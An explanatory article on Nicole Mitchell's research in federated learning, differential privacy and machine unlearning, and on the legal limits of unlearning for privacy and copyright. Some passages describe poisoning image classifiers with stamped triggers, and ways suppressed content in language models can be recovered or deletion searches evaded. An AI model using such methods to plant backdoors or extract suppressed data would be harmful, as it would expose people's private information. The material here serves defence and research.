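# Nicole Mitchell on the limits of machine unlearning for generative AI policy

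## Nicole Mitchell's research on federated learning and privacy

Nicole Elyse Mitchell is a machine learning researcher at Google Research. Most of her published work concerns federated learning, a way of training one shared model across many phones or organisations, which send in model updates and keep their raw data. She and 34 co-authors also wrote the first version of *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (December 2024), a position paper on methods that try to remove the effect of chosen training data from a finished model, or to stop the model from producing chosen content. The paper argues that these methods cannot by themselves meet the requirements of privacy law, copyright law or AI safety policy. Mitchell's own research had mostly concerned systems that restrict what a server or a finished model can reveal about any one person, rather than methods for removing the effects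 of data after training.

Mitchell studied computer science at Rice University in Houston, earning a bachelor's degree in December 2018 and a master's in May 2020, according to her curriculum vitae, Mitchell (2022). Her thesis used machine learning on molecular graphs to predict where the body will metabolise a drug. In 2020 she also attended a weekly seminar on federal policymaking at Rice's Baker Institute for Public Policy. She joined the Google AI Residency, a research training programme, in February 2021. According to her personal page, she worked there with Johannes Ballé, Jakub Konečný and Zachary Charles on compression for federated learning. She then stayed at Google Research. Her staff profile, Google Research's *Nicole Mitchell*, lists her interests as trustworthy and efficient machine learning, and a third-party directory entry, The Org's *Nicole Mitchell*, describes her as a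 research scientist there working on "models that forget". Her page in a computer science bibliography, dblp's *Nicole Mitchell*, also includes four reviews of library-science books from 2008 to 2011 that a librarian of the same name wrote.

### A spam filter trained without collecting the messages

In November 2022 Mitchell and Adam Pearce wrote *How Federated Learning Protects Privacy*, Google PAIR's interactive introduction to the field for general readers. Its main example is a spam filter for a chat app. In centralised training, every user's messages go to a server, which trains a model on all of them, so users have to trust the server's owner. Alternatively, each phone could train its own filter on its own messages, perhaps overnight while it charges. No data would leave the phone, but one person's messages are a small training set. If a new scam about car warranties starts circulating,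 Alice's filter will miss it until she has marked several such messages herself, even if Bob flagged similar ones last week.

Federated learning lets Alice benefit from Bob's flags. The server sends the current model to a group of phones. Each phone trains the model for a few steps on local messages and sends back the resulting change, called an update. The server averages the updates, applies the average to the shared model and starts another round. This procedure is called federated averaging, or FedAvg. A toy spam filter needs only one round, while more sophisticated models need many. With billions of phones available, the server samples a small fraction for each round, and a typical phone takes part a few times at most.

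The messages stay on the phones, but the updates carry information about them. In the spam example, the server could see how often each user marks particular words as spam and guess what that user talks about. When a phone has very little data, its update comes close to revealing the messages themselves. Logistic regression, a simple classifier, turns a weighted sum of word counts into a probability p. The gradient from one message (the direction in which the model's error rises fastest, so training moves the weights the opposite way) is (p − y)x, where x is the list of word counts and y is 1 for spam and 0 otherwise. An update from a single message is therefore that message's word counts multiplied by one number.

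Secure aggregation closes this gap with a cryptographic protocol that gives the server the sum of the updates but hides the individual ones. Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol hold the values 3, 5 and 1. Each pair agrees on a secret random number, which one adds and the other subtracts. Alice and Bob use 40, Alice and Carol use 17, and Bob and Carol use 25. Alice sends 3 + 40 + 17 = 60, Bob sends 5 − 40 + 25 = −10, and Carol sends 1 − 17 − 25 = −41. None of these numbers is informative alone, but they add up to 9, the true total. Google PAIR notes that more elaborate protocols don't need a connection between every pair of users and still work when some phones drop out midway.

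Even a perfectly protected sum can reveal that someone took part. In the explainer's example, a group of users trains a temperature map, and one of them is known to wear a sweater everywhere and complain of the cold. If the map is less accurate than expected, an observer can infer that this person probably took part. That disclosure does little harm, but revealing that someone took part in a medical trial could be more serious, and more complex models can leak more.

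Differential privacy addresses this problem with a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change the result of training. Let M be a randomised training procedure, and let D and D′ be two datasets that are identical except that one of them also contains all the data of a single user. M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy at the level of users if, for every set S of possible trained models and with D and D′ in either order,

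Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

A small ε means strong privacy. At ε = 1, one person's participation can make an outcome at most about 2.7 times as likely, apart from the small allowance δ.

Two operations produce the guarantee. First, the system clips each user's update by shrinking any update vector longer than a fixed length C to length C, so removing one user changes the sum of the updates by at most C. Second, the system adds random noise in proportion to C, which makes a change of that size hard to distinguish from chance. The noise reduces accuracy, but less so with more users, because the server divides the sum, including the noise, by the number of users.

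If every phone adds its own noise before sending anything, users need to trust almost nobody, but *Samplable Anonymous Aggregation for Private Federated Data Analysis* (2023) points out that such local methods are provably limited. Adding noise once, to the combined update, usually gives a better model, but the individual updates then need some other protection until they are combined. Secure aggregation is one option.

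### Compressing the updates

Mitchell's first project at Google aimed to shrink the updates that phones send in federated learning. Phones often have slow connections, and a model with ten million parameters, at the usual 32 bits each, requires every phone to upload 40 megabytes per round. In *Optimizing the Communication-Accuracy Trade-off in Federated Learning with Rate-Distortion Theory*, Mitchell, Charles and colleagues (2022) first measured real updates. They found much the same distribution across tasks, training rounds and types of network layer, with most values clustered symmetrically around zero and a few large ones. They designed their compression code for that typical case, whereas several rival methods offered guarantees for the worst case. They also wanted a method that needed no memory of earlier rounds, because a phone that takes part only once cannot correct its compression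 error in a later round.

The server first chooses a step size Δ. The phone divides each value u in its update by Δ and randomly rounds the result up or down to a whole number, with the odds set by the fractional part. If u = 0.9 and Δ = 0.5, then u/Δ = 1.8, which becomes 2 with probability 0.8 and 1 with probability 0.2. The average is still 1.8, so the errors tend to cancel when the server combines updates from many phones. A larger Δ gives a coarser update and more zeros.

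The phone then encodes the whole numbers, replacing each run of zeros with its length and each non-zero value with a sign bit and a magnitude. Run lengths and magnitudes both use the Elias gamma code, which writes a positive integer in binary and puts one zero in front for every binary digit after the first, so 1 becomes 1, 2 becomes 010 and 4 becomes 00100. Small numbers, which are common here, get short codes. Gamma has no code for zero, so the phone adds one to each run length before encoding it.

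Here is the rounded update (0, 0, 0, 2, 0, −1), with 0 standing for a plus sign and 1 for a minus:

| Part of the update | What the phone encodes | Code | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | run of 3, sent as 4 | 00100 | 5 |
| 2 | plus sign | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | magnitude 2 | 010 | 3 |
| 0 | run of 1, sent as 2 | 010 | 3 |
| −1 | minus sign | 1 | 1 |
| −1 | magnitude 1 | 1 | 1 |

The message is 14 bits long, while six uncompressed values would take 192 bits. Real updates contain much longer runs, so the average size can fall below one bit per parameter. For example, a thousand zeros followed by a single 1 take 21 bits, or about 0.02 bits per value.

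There remains the choice of Δ. Mitchell and her co-authors treated it as a problem in rate–distortion theory, the branch of information theory that studies how much accuracy a given number of bits can buy. Let R be the total number of bits that all phones send, and let D be the total squared difference between the original updates and the decoded ones. The aim is to minimise

R + λD,

where λ sets the price of error. A high λ favours a fine Δ and long messages. Final model accuracy would be the natural thing to put in place of D, but no phone can compute it, and the experiments showed that D tracks accuracy well. In principle each phone could search for its own best Δ. When the researchers let the phones do this, for a given λ they nearly all picked the same value, so the published method drops the search and lets the server set one Δ for everyone.

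The tests covered recognition of small photographs (CIFAR-100) and handwritten characters (EMNIST), as well as next-word and tag prediction on posts from the programming forum Stack Overflow. Each run lasted 1,500 rounds with 50 randomly chosen clients per round. The comparison methods were Top-K, which sends only the largest values; DRIVE, which applies a random rotation and keeps one bit per value; 3LC, which reduces values to three levels; and QSGD, a method similar to Mitchell's that first rescales every client's update to the same length.

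Mitchell and colleagues' method clearly outperformed Top-K, DRIVE and 3LC. It was roughly level with QSGD on CIFAR-100 and EMNIST, and ahead of it on Stack Overflow, where clients differ far more from one another. The researchers attribute this to QSGD's rescaling, which in effect gives each client a different Δ and wastes bits mainly when updates vary in size. Mitchell writes in her CV that the method cut the bits per parameter from 32 to 0.1 with no loss of accuracy on several benchmarks. This 320-fold reduction is her own one-line summary of results that the paper presents as curves of accuracy against bit rate.

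Earlier researchers had preferred fixed-length codes partly because they work with secure aggregation, in which the server adds up masked numbers without reading them. Variable-length messages have to be decoded before they can be added together. The paper leaves compatibility with privacy protocols to future work, so a system that uses its method to save communication does not automatically have the protections in the spam example.

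### Larger models and whole users

Three later projects moved towards language models. *Leveraging Function Space Aggregation for Federated Learning at Scale* (Dhawan, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) introduces FedFish, which changes how the server averages clients' models. When phones train for a long time on very different data, their models drift apart, and a plain average may not work well for any of them. FedFish weights each parameter by an estimate of its Fisher information, which is roughly how strongly a client's predictions depend on it. If one client has a parameter at 1 with weight 9 and another has it at 0 with weight 1, the plain average is 0.5 and FedFish gives 0.9. After federated pretraining on C4, a large collection of web text, and brief tuning on individual Stack Overflow users' data, FedFish improved next-word prediction by 5 to 7% over FedAvg. The basic version doubles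 the upload per round because clients send these weights along with their parameters, but longer local training can offset this by reducing the number of rounds.

Dataset Grouper, also from 2023, is a software library that splits datasets into groups, such as web pages by site, so that researchers can simulate federated training without using actual phones. According to the abstract on the Google Research page, it allowed simulations with language models of hundreds of millions to billions of parameters. At that scale, FedAvg behaved more like meta-learning than like minimising average error, producing models well suited to later adaptation.

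The project closest to the unlearning debate is *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models with User-Level Differential Privacy* (Charles, Ganesh and colleagues, 2024), which Mitchell co-wrote. A company that tunes a model on email may hold thousands of messages from one person, and a guarantee that covers each message separately can leave that person exposed. The paper compares two ways of covering everything a user contributed. Example-level sampling draws individual messages, clips the gradient of each and adds enough noise to cover a user's full allotment of messages. User-level sampling draws users, averages each one's gradients and clips the average, much as federated learning does. The researchers proved a tight privacy bound for example-level sampling. Their ε grows almost linearly with the number of examples per user, rather than exponentially as in older calculations, so the same guarantee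 requires far less noise.

In tests on a model with 350 million parameters, user-level sampling generally performed better. The 2024 preprint lists strong privacy among the conditions that favour it, but Ganesh and Charles (2025), in *Fine-tuning LLMs with user-level differential privacy*, name strong privacy as an exception on one of the two datasets, a collection of news articles. Both methods outperformed the model without fine-tuning. According to the preprint, its ε values are for comparing methods and should not be quoted as guarantees for sensitive data, because the experiments shuffled the data while the proofs assume random sampling.

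Practice has changed since this research. Google has released VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter language model that Help Net Security's *Google introduces VaultGemma, a differentially private LLM built for secure data handling* describes as trained with differential privacy. In federated learning, Daly, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward provably private learning from federated data*, report a keyboard model with a privacy budget a third the size of its predecessor's. In their system, phones upload encrypted training data to secure server hardware that runs only publicly logged programs. It has so far trained models of up to 10 million parameters.

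### Limits before training, removal afterwards

Differential privacy limits the influence of every participant, including those who never object, and it reduces accuracy and adds computation whether or not anyone later requests deletion. When a user does withdraw, the developer already has a bound on how far the existing model's distribution can differ from that of a model trained without that person. The bound loosens as ε grows, from a factor of 2.7 at ε = 1 to nearly 3,000 at ε = 8.

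Unlearning starts with an existing model, usually one whose developer set no such limit. *Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)* (Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues, 2025), which Mitchell co-wrote, defines the task as removing the effect of a subset of training data from a trained model. Ribero (2026), in *New framework for auditing machine unlearning*, says the usual motive is to avoid retraining. The developer has to find an influence that nobody measured during training and then show that it is gone. A limit set in advance makes that search unnecessary, but only for one person's contribution. If thousands of people typed the same sentence, the guarantee still allows the model to reproduce it after any one of them has left.

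## Why removing training data and suppressing outputs are different goals

Deleting one person's data and keeping a particular sentence out of a model's answers are separate tasks. Mitchell and her co-authors wrote their position paper because many researchers and organisations were treating them as one. The collaboration grew out of conversations around a workshop in Washington on 15 April 2024, "Evaluating Generative AI Systems: the Good, the Bad, and the Hype". The GenLaw Center, which works on generative AI and law, announced it as a discussion of misconceptions about what evaluation can do and what policymakers want from it. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Convenes Experts in Evaluating Generative AI*, machine learning experts, engineers, policymakers, lawyers and advocacy groups met at Georgetown's law school. Katherine Lee and the law professor James Grimmelmann, both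 future co-authors, took part. Lee spoke in the introduction, and Grimmelmann blogged the talks live. His *GenLaw DC Workshop* (2024) reports that Lee described a "major policy push" that included the Biden executive order on AI and new privacy legislation.

The team showed early versions at a second workshop that year before posting the full text in December. The October 2025 revision has 37 authors, two more than the first version, and NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, accepted it for its position-paper track. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Cooper, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2025) brings together computer scientists such as Percy Liang and Yejin Choi, the copyright scholars Pamela Samuelson and Mark Lemley, and the social researcher danah boyd. Mitchell is listed thirteenth and is not marked as a first author.

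The 2024 and 2025 versions reach the same conclusion. The 2025 version moves the definitions of what one might want to unlearn to an appendix and discusses copyright before privacy. The only substantive change is that the 2024 closing discussion draws on four mismatches between methods and goals, while the 2025 version adds a fifth, on side effects. The 2024 version had covered side effects more briefly, for instance in a caution to judges about how unlearning affects unrelated content.

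### From one record to a whole subject

Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, trace the term "unlearning" to a 2015 paper by Cao and Yang, who imagined systems that could forget chosen data "completely and quickly". Most early work responded to data protection law, above all the right to erasure in the EU's GDPR. It typically dealt with classifiers, which sort inputs into categories such as spam and not spam. People who withdrew wanted their records removed from the training data. They had little reason to fear that a classifier would reproduce those records, because it could only output a label.

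A model that writes text can reproduce records from its training data. Researchers began to use "unlearning" to mean preventing this, and later to mean stopping a model from producing toxic language, passages from Harry Potter or advice on weapons, whether or not anyone could list the training examples responsible. Mitchell and her co-authors found 810 papers on unlearning posted to a preprint server by 4 December 2024, 428 of them from that year. Only 106 of the 790 posted since 2016 mentioned the GDPR or the right to be forgotten in their abstracts, although more may have done so in the text.

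The paper uses "observed information" for whatever is in a model's training data, such as the line "Susan's phone number is 555-123-4567". A model can also produce "latent information", which it derives by generalising. If the training data includes the facts that Carlos is going to Susan's house for a party on Thursday and that Susan lives in Philadelphia, the model can deduce that Carlos will be in Philadelphia on Thursday, even though no training document says so. Larger abstractions, such as Cubism or mathematical reasoning, combine observed and latent information, and the paper doesn't try to separate them from simpler latent information. A developer can search a dataset for Susan's number and delete it, but has no comparable list of the examples from which a model learned Cubism.

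### What the methods guarantee

Suppose Susan asks a company to delete her number from a finished language model. The most direct response is to remove the line containing it from the dataset and retrain the model from scratch. The line cannot influence the new parameters because it is no longer in the training data. However, this requires a complete training run, which is often prohibitively expensive for the largest models.

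Structural removal reduces the retraining needed to delete data, but it requires planning ahead. A developer might divide the data into ten parts, train a separate model on each and combine their answers, so that deleting Susan's line means retraining only one of the ten models. This gives the same guarantee as full retraining. But the developer must have trained the system this way from the start, which rules out existing models such as Meta's Llama 3, and the method still takes a great deal of computation at the scale of generative AI.

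Approximate removal edits the finished model so that it resembles the one that retraining would have produced. Triantafillou and colleagues give a standard definition. Let A be a randomised training procedure, D the full dataset, F the forget set (the examples to remove) and U the unlearning procedure. U achieves (ε, δ)-unlearning if, for every set R of possible models,

Pr[U(A(D), F, D) ∈ R] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D ∖ F) ∈ R] + δ,

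and if the inequality also holds with the two probabilities exchanged. The formula closely resembles the one for differential privacy, but it compares an edited model with a retrained one. At ε = δ = 0 nobody could tell them apart, even with full access to the parameters. The guarantee is otherwise probabilistic, and it lapses if the developer's model departs from the assumptions behind the proof, even if the method still seems to work.

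Output suppression tries to keep certain content out of the answers users see, without trying to undo the model's training. One approach is to train the model further. For example, gradient ascent reverses the usual training step on chosen examples, so the model becomes less likely to produce them. Other methods teach the model to answer "I don't know" or overwrite one fact with another. These methods tend to take much less computation than retraining, and they can target latent information and concepts as well as observed data, but they cannot guarantee that the model will never produce the content. Another approach is to use filters, which leave the model unchanged. An input filter blocks requests for Susan's number, and an output filter checks each answer before the user sees it. Many filters are classifiers and make mistakes. A filter for Susan's number may also need a record of it, so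 the company would have to keep the data she asked it to delete.

Mitchell and her co-authors remark that suppression arguably has nothing to do with unlearning and looks more like alignment, the further training that shapes a model's behaviour. Two later papers try to clarify the vocabulary but define "unlearning" differently. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, would reserve "machine unlearning" for matching a model retrained with a precisely defined forget set left out. Triantafillou and colleagues call that "untraining" and use "unlearning" for removing a whole concept on the basis of some examples of it, so that the result matches a model that never saw any instance of the concept. A filter would not count as unlearning under either definition.

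### The five mismatches

Output suppression does not replace removal. If the company trains its model to withhold Susan's number, the line has still shaped the parameters. That follows from the definitions, but how easily the number can be recovered is an empirical question, and the evidence so far is unfavourable to suppression. Yoon and colleagues cite studies in which rephrasing a question or asking it in another language often recovered supposedly forgotten content. A little further training can also restore it, as can quantisation, a routine form of compression that stores parameters less precisely. Where the law forbids training on some material at all, as with child sexual abuse material, suppressing the outputs may not be enough.

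Common tests can miss the difference between removing data and suppressing outputs because a model scores well on them by failing to give the old answer. A model that refuses every question gets an excellent score, even though a model retrained without the data might have answered some of them correctly. The widely used TOFU benchmark compares the edited model with a retrained one, but Yoon and colleagues point out that several later papers used TOFU without that comparison.

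Removing training data does not ensure that a model's outputs are suppressed. Triantafillou and colleagues illustrate this with a model that recognises shapes. If the developer deletes two circles and a star and then retrains, all three examples are fully removed. The new model still recognises the deleted circles because many other circles remain in the training data, but it gets the star wrong because few other stars do. The memorisation score measures this difference. It is the probability that a model gets an example right after training on it, minus the probability after training on everything else. A phone number that occurs in a single document should score high if the model can recite it, since the digits can't be worked out from general knowledge. Deleting the number should stop the model from reciting it, provided the developer finds every copy.

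Finding every copy of a passage in the training data is hard. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained language models of up to 2.8 billion parameters from scratch, then prompted them with the first 25 tokens (words or word fragments) of every training document. If a model produced the next 25 exactly, they deleted that 50-token passage wherever it appeared verbatim in the training data. A new model trained on the remaining data still completed about 40% of the deleted passages word for word. Many of the passages it completed had near-duplicates or shorter fragments elsewhere in the data. Others were simple patterns, such as counting, that a model can continue without having seen them.

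The 40% figure applies only to passages that the first model could already recite, so it is not the chance that an arbitrary deleted line will survive. When the researchers also deleted partial matches, the share fell to about 1%, which suggests that the main problem was that the search had missed partial copies. Someone can also evade the search deliberately. In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned models on datasets that shared no run of tokens above a set length with a target passage, and still got models to reproduce it. In Susan's case, a friend's email with the number typed in a different format might undo the deletion.

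A model is also distinct from its outputs, which depend on the prompt as well as the parameters. In the paper's example, a user supplies a few details about a person, p₀, and the model infers p₀'s health status from what it has learned about similar people, all of whom agreed to the use of their data. Deleting p₀'s records won't prevent this, because the inference never relied on them. Even a wrong guess may violate p₀'s privacy. Phone numbers are safer in this respect because one person's number can't be inferred from other people's, though a user can always type it into the prompt. Models can make inferences like the one about p₀ because they generalise, but the accuracy of those inferences, which determines much of the practical risk, has to be measured.

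Removing training data and suppressing outputs differ even more in deployed products. In their survey *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, which also covers AI agents, Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) point out that information can survive outside the model in search indexes, caches and an assistant's long-term memory, and can return from there after the developer has changed the model. Susan's number might be gone from the parameters but still be in the notes saved by somebody's assistant.

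Outputs are also different from the uses people make of them. An assistant that gives out Susan's phone number may be helping a stalker or a colleague who is running late. The number is the same in both cases, so a filter that checks only the answer cannot tell them apart. In practice, this matters most for dual-use knowledge, which serves both beneficial and harmful ends.

By contrast, only testing can show whether unlearning has side effects. A filter loose enough to catch every way of writing Susan's number may block other people's numbers too, and a model trained to withhold hers may become less likely to give out a hospital's. Such damage depends on the method and the target and doesn't follow from the definition of removal. Mitchell's technical work on unlearning includes an example.

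### Redirecting corrupted data

That work, with Stefan Schoepf, Eleni Triantafillou and four others, concerns a developer who learns after training that some images had wrong labels or that an attacker had tampered with them. Schoepf and colleagues sort these problems by discovery rate, which is the share of the bad data that the developer has found, and by regularity, which is how much the bad examples have in common. Random mislabelling has low regularity, and swapping the labels of two classes has moderate regularity. In a high-regularity attack, someone stamps the same small mark on many images and labels them all as one class, so the model learns to associate the mark with that class.

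Retraining solves the problem if the developer has found all the bad images. Otherwise, the new model learns again from those left in the dataset. Random labelling errors mostly affect only the mislabelled images. But if the bad images carry a stamped mark, a few leftover examples are enough to teach the model to misclassify other images with that mark. Retraining has still removed the forget set perfectly by the formal definition, but the developer needs to remove a concept using an incomplete set of examples. Triantafillou and colleagues later proposed calling this unlearning.

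The team's method, REM, first adds new, randomly initialised neurons to the trained network. It then trains the original neurons to stop giving the wrong labels on the discovered bad images. This step uses no other data, so it can't retrain the network on undiscovered bad images, but it reduces the model's accuracy. To restore it, REM trains the enlarged network on the full dataset, including the bad images. Every image passes through all the original neurons and a random selection of the new ones, except that the discovered bad images all share one selection. The new neurons in that selection absorb the corruption, while the original neurons relearn what they need from the clean images. An extra term in the training objective continues to train the original neurons not to give the wrong labels. Finally, REM discards the new neurons and whatever they have absorbed.

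The researchers tested REM on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and SVHN, a set of house numbers from street images, using a different type of network for each. They corrupted 1,000 images and averaged the results over three levels of regularity and ten discovery rates, from 10% to 100%. In the table below, "healed" is the percentage of corrupted images that the model assigns to their true class, and "utility" is its accuracy on clean test images. The combined score multiplies the two.

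| Method | Healed (CIFAR-10) | Utility (CIFAR-10) | Combined (CIFAR-10) | Combined (SVHN) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REM | 81.2 | 90.5 | 73.4 | 73.3 |
| Negative preference optimisation | 64.8 | 87.6 | 56.4 | 65.6 |
| Gradient ascent | 64.0 | 87.0 | 55.5 | 67.1 |
| Retraining from scratch | 53.6 | 90.5 | 48.5 | 56.4 |
| Potion | 49.4 | 53.1 | 36.2 | ran out of memory |
| No unlearning | 35.3 | 89.9 | 31.7 | 51.0 |

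Retraining preserved accuracy but healed little more than half of the corrupted images. REM uses negative preference optimisation, a gentler relative of gradient ascent, in its second step, so comparing the rows for the two methods shows roughly what redirection adds. Potion, which was built for poisoned data, weakens the parameters that seem most responsible for the bad examples. It does well against stamped marks, but across all the tasks it cut accuracy on clean images to 53%. In one test with the stamped mark, the developer knew of half the bad images. The original network gave the attacker's label to 99% of the bad images, and five rounds of REM reduced this to about 10%, which is chance level with ten classes.

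These experiments neither refute nor confirm the position paper's claims about generative models, because an image classifier with ten possible answers cannot output a phone number or learn new facts from a prompt. Schoepf and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that language models follow a similar pattern, in which simple measures during training can limit word-for-word memorisation but concepts are harder to keep out.

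### Recommendations and a forecast

The position paper ends with five recommendations. The first is to treat unlearning as one tool among several, alongside usage policies and licences that restrict what people may do with a model. The paper also recommends that researchers evaluate each method against a specific legal regime, which takes more than a layperson's reading of the statute. It recommends examining the whole system as well, because filters also help suppress outputs. A company that publishes its model's parameters cannot count on others to run those filters.

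The fourth recommendation, addressed mainly to judges and policymakers, is to set reasonable expectations. A regulator might ask whether a developer made its best efforts to remove the data and suppress related outputs, and not impose massive fines if something still gets through. Lastly, Cooper and colleagues advise against hoping for a model that can do "everything but X", which they compare to what the computer scientist Ed Felten calls the "Fallacy of the Almost-General-Purpose Computer". They write that a toaster cannot design a bioweapon, but it also can't do much besides make toast.

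The advice on expectations relies on a forecast that unlearning methods are unlikely to improve much "anytime soon", and that a few more years of research probably won't be enough to meet policymakers' goals. The mismatches support only part of that forecast. No better algorithm will reveal a user's intentions in the text of an answer, or make deleting a person's records erase what other people's data imply about that person. Finding every copy of a phone number, making structural removal practical and reducing side effects are engineering problems. For these, the forecast is a judgement about the pace of research. Xu and colleagues, who reviewed work up to 25 August 2026, found that tests on models alone still could not establish that information was gone from a deployed system and would stay gone after later updates.

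## Deletion requests under privacy law and copyright claims

Photographs are harder to recognise in a dataset than a phone number. Suppose Susan asks a company to delete hers from the training data of an image generator. In the EU, she would rely on the right to erasure in Article 17 of the GDPR. It requires whoever controls personal data to erase it without undue delay on certain grounds, such as withdrawn consent or unlawful processing. The right has exceptions for freedom of expression, legal obligations and some research.

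Article 17 clearly applies to photographs in the company's dataset, but lawyers disagree about whether it also applies to the trained model. Cooper and colleagues note that machine learning researchers often assume it does, but consider the question open themselves. They think that requiring a company to erase a whole model at one person's request would probably be too broad a reading of the article, because the data of thousands of other people shaped the same parameters.

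European regulators have disagreed about whether language models contain personal data. In July 2024 Hamburg's data protection commissioner argued that they store none, so people have rights over a model's inputs and outputs but not over the model itself. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, rejected that as a general rule in Opinion 28/2024 that December. Under the opinion, a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous, and so falls outside the GDPR, only if the likelihood of extracting that data or obtaining it through queries is insignificant. Regulators must assess this case by case, considering all the means someone is reasonably likely to use.

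AB 1008, in force since January 2025, amended the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) to specify that personal information can exist in abstract digital formats, including AI systems capable of outputting it. The amendment does not explain how a business should delete that information from such a system. The CCPA's deletion right is narrower than the European one. It covers information that a business collected from the consumer, so it fits photographs that Susan uploaded better than ones a web crawler found.

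A business in California has 45 days to respond to a deletion request and can extend this once, to 90 days. Cooper and colleagues give the first period as 45 business days, but the statute uses the word "days" and the state's regulations specify calendar days. The GDPR allows one month, which can be extended by two more. Few developers could retrain a large model for each request within these deadlines. They could collect requests and act on them at the next scheduled retraining, but according to Gray and Smith (2025), in *Technologist Roundtable*, companies may hesitate because removing a lot of data can make the model worse. In the future, developers may also update an existing base model more often than they train a new one.

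### Which photographs to delete

The company has to find the photographs before retraining. Deletion laws tend to be written for records that belong to a customer account, but image datasets are rarely organised by who supplied a picture, let alone who appears in it. Face recognition software could search for Susan, but it would have to scan everybody else's face too, and it would still miss some pictures of her and match some strangers.

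Even with perfect software, someone would have to decide what belongs in the forget set. A portrait of Susan clearly does. A family photograph also shows relatives who have made no request and may want the picture kept, and other photographs show her only walking past in the background. A narrow forget set leaves pictures from which the model can still learn her face, while a broad one deletes much of other people's data. Cooper and colleagues do not propose a rule, and no algorithm can determine the answer, because the choice depends on what the right to deletion is meant to protect.

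Retraining the generator without Susan's pictures may be enough if she objects to the company using them without permission, but it may not be if she is worried about what the generator can still draw.

### Hiding information without erasing it

Search engines offer a precedent for hiding information that remains in storage. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2014 that people could ask Google to remove certain links from the results for their name, even if the linked page stayed online. Cooper and colleagues compare output suppression to a second judgment, from 2019, that required Google to hide results but not necessarily to delete the underlying data.

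The 2019 dispute was about territory, as a footnote in the paper acknowledges. France's regulator wanted Google to delist links on every version of its search engine worldwide. The court required this only on the versions for EU member states, along with measures that "effectively prevent or, at the very least, seriously discourage" people searching in the EU from reaching the links. The judgment shows that European law sometimes accepts imperfect suppression, but the court did not decide that suppression can replace erasure when a company holds the data itself, as the developer of an image generator does.

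Like the filter for her phone number, a filter for Susan's face would need a record to check outputs against. That record would be a photograph or a numerical template made from one, which is biometric information. Facebook faced a similar problem when it asked users to upload intimate images that others might spread, so that it could find and remove copies. A digital fingerprint of the exact file would reveal less, but it wouldn't match a newly generated picture of the same person.

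### Deleting the whole model

Regulators have sometimes required companies to delete models outright, a remedy known as algorithmic disgorgement. A 2021 settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission required Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, to delete the face recognition models and algorithms it had built with customers' pictures. The European Data Protection Board's opinion also lists deleting the model among the measures regulators may order after unlawful training, if deletion is proportionate.

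Deleting a model is certain to remove the data from it and requires no unlearning, but everyone else who uses the model loses it too. That loss was modest for a start-up's face recognition system and would be far greater for a general-purpose model with millions of users. Targeted unlearning appeals to policymakers as a middle course between deleting the model and doing nothing.

### A copyrighted mouse

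A copyright complaint often begins with a model's output. Suppose Disney objects that an image generator draws Mickey Mouse on request. US copyright law protects original expression but not the ideas or facts in a work, so Disney would have to show that the developer's system copied its work and that the result is substantially similar in protected expression. Courts have no formula for judging substantial similarity. In *Rentmeester v. Nike* (2018), a photographer had taken a picture of Michael Jordan leaping towards a basketball hoop, and Nike later staged a similar photograph. An appeals court found no infringement because the photographer did not own the idea of the pose, and Nike's picture expressed it differently.

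An unlearning method needs a target that a computer can measure, and substantial similarity does not provide one. The same colour scheme may be protected expression in one work and not in another. Training a model not to imitate one picture of Mickey Mouse may have little effect on its imitations of another. A filter that blocks every Mickey would also block lawful drawings, because the version in the 1928 film *Steamboat Willie* has been in the US public domain since January 2024, though Disney still holds rights in later versions.

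Even a substantially similar picture may be fair use. Courts consider the purpose of the use, the nature of the original, how much of it the user took and the effect on its market. A parody is more likely to qualify than a picture that competes with Disney's own merchandise. The generator might produce the same image for either use, and it usually has no information about how the image will be used. Training can have a different legal status from outputs. In the cases most similar to training, including the 2015 decision on Google's scanning of books, courts have treated intermediate copies as fair use.

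Removing Disney's pictures from the training data would not necessarily solve the problem. The developers of CommonCanvas, a text-to-image model, trained it only on pictures with Creative Commons licences, which let others reuse a work on stated terms. The dataset contains no unlicensed copies of Disney's images, but it includes people's own photographs from places such as Disney World. When prompted with "Mickey Mouse", the model draws a recognisable version of the character. The tourists who licensed their photographs had no right to license Mickey himself. Cooper and colleagues say only that a court could find the output substantially similar. They offer the case as an illustration and do not measure how often this happens.

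### Did the work cause the output?

A developer might hope to use retraining as a defence, since someone who creates a similar work independently does not infringe copyright. The developer would train a second model without the plaintiff's picture, show that it produced much the same image, and argue that the picture therefore cannot have caused the first model's output.

CommonCanvas shows the flaw in this argument. The second model may have learned the character from fan art, a photographed toy or an unnoticed duplicate, all of which derive from the plaintiff's work. A matching output is therefore at least as much evidence that the developer removed too little as it is evidence of independent creation. Access to a work also helps to prove copying, and training on a photograph of a Mickey costume gives a model some access to the design.

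The plaintiff might argue the opposite, that if a model retrained without the picture draws something quite different, the picture was perhaps responsible for the original output. But training involves chance, such as the order of the examples, and two models trained on the same data can answer the same prompt differently. Training many models with the picture and many without it would average out these chance differences, much as the memorisation score does, but it would multiply the cost and would not solve the problem of indirect copies.

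The parties could also argue about how to retrain. In *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests*, Ribero, Schrab and Gretton (2026) retrained a small image classifier without ten chosen pictures, then repeated the retraining with half as many training steps and, separately, with a different batch size. Their statistical test, when set to tolerate no differences, distinguished both variants from the first retrained model every time. An expert witness who chose different training settings might therefore reach a different conclusion about causation.

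### Whether a model contains copies

Cooper and colleagues chose not to address whether a model's parameters can themselves be an infringing copy. Courts have since had to decide that question, and the answer affects what an unlearning method would have to do.

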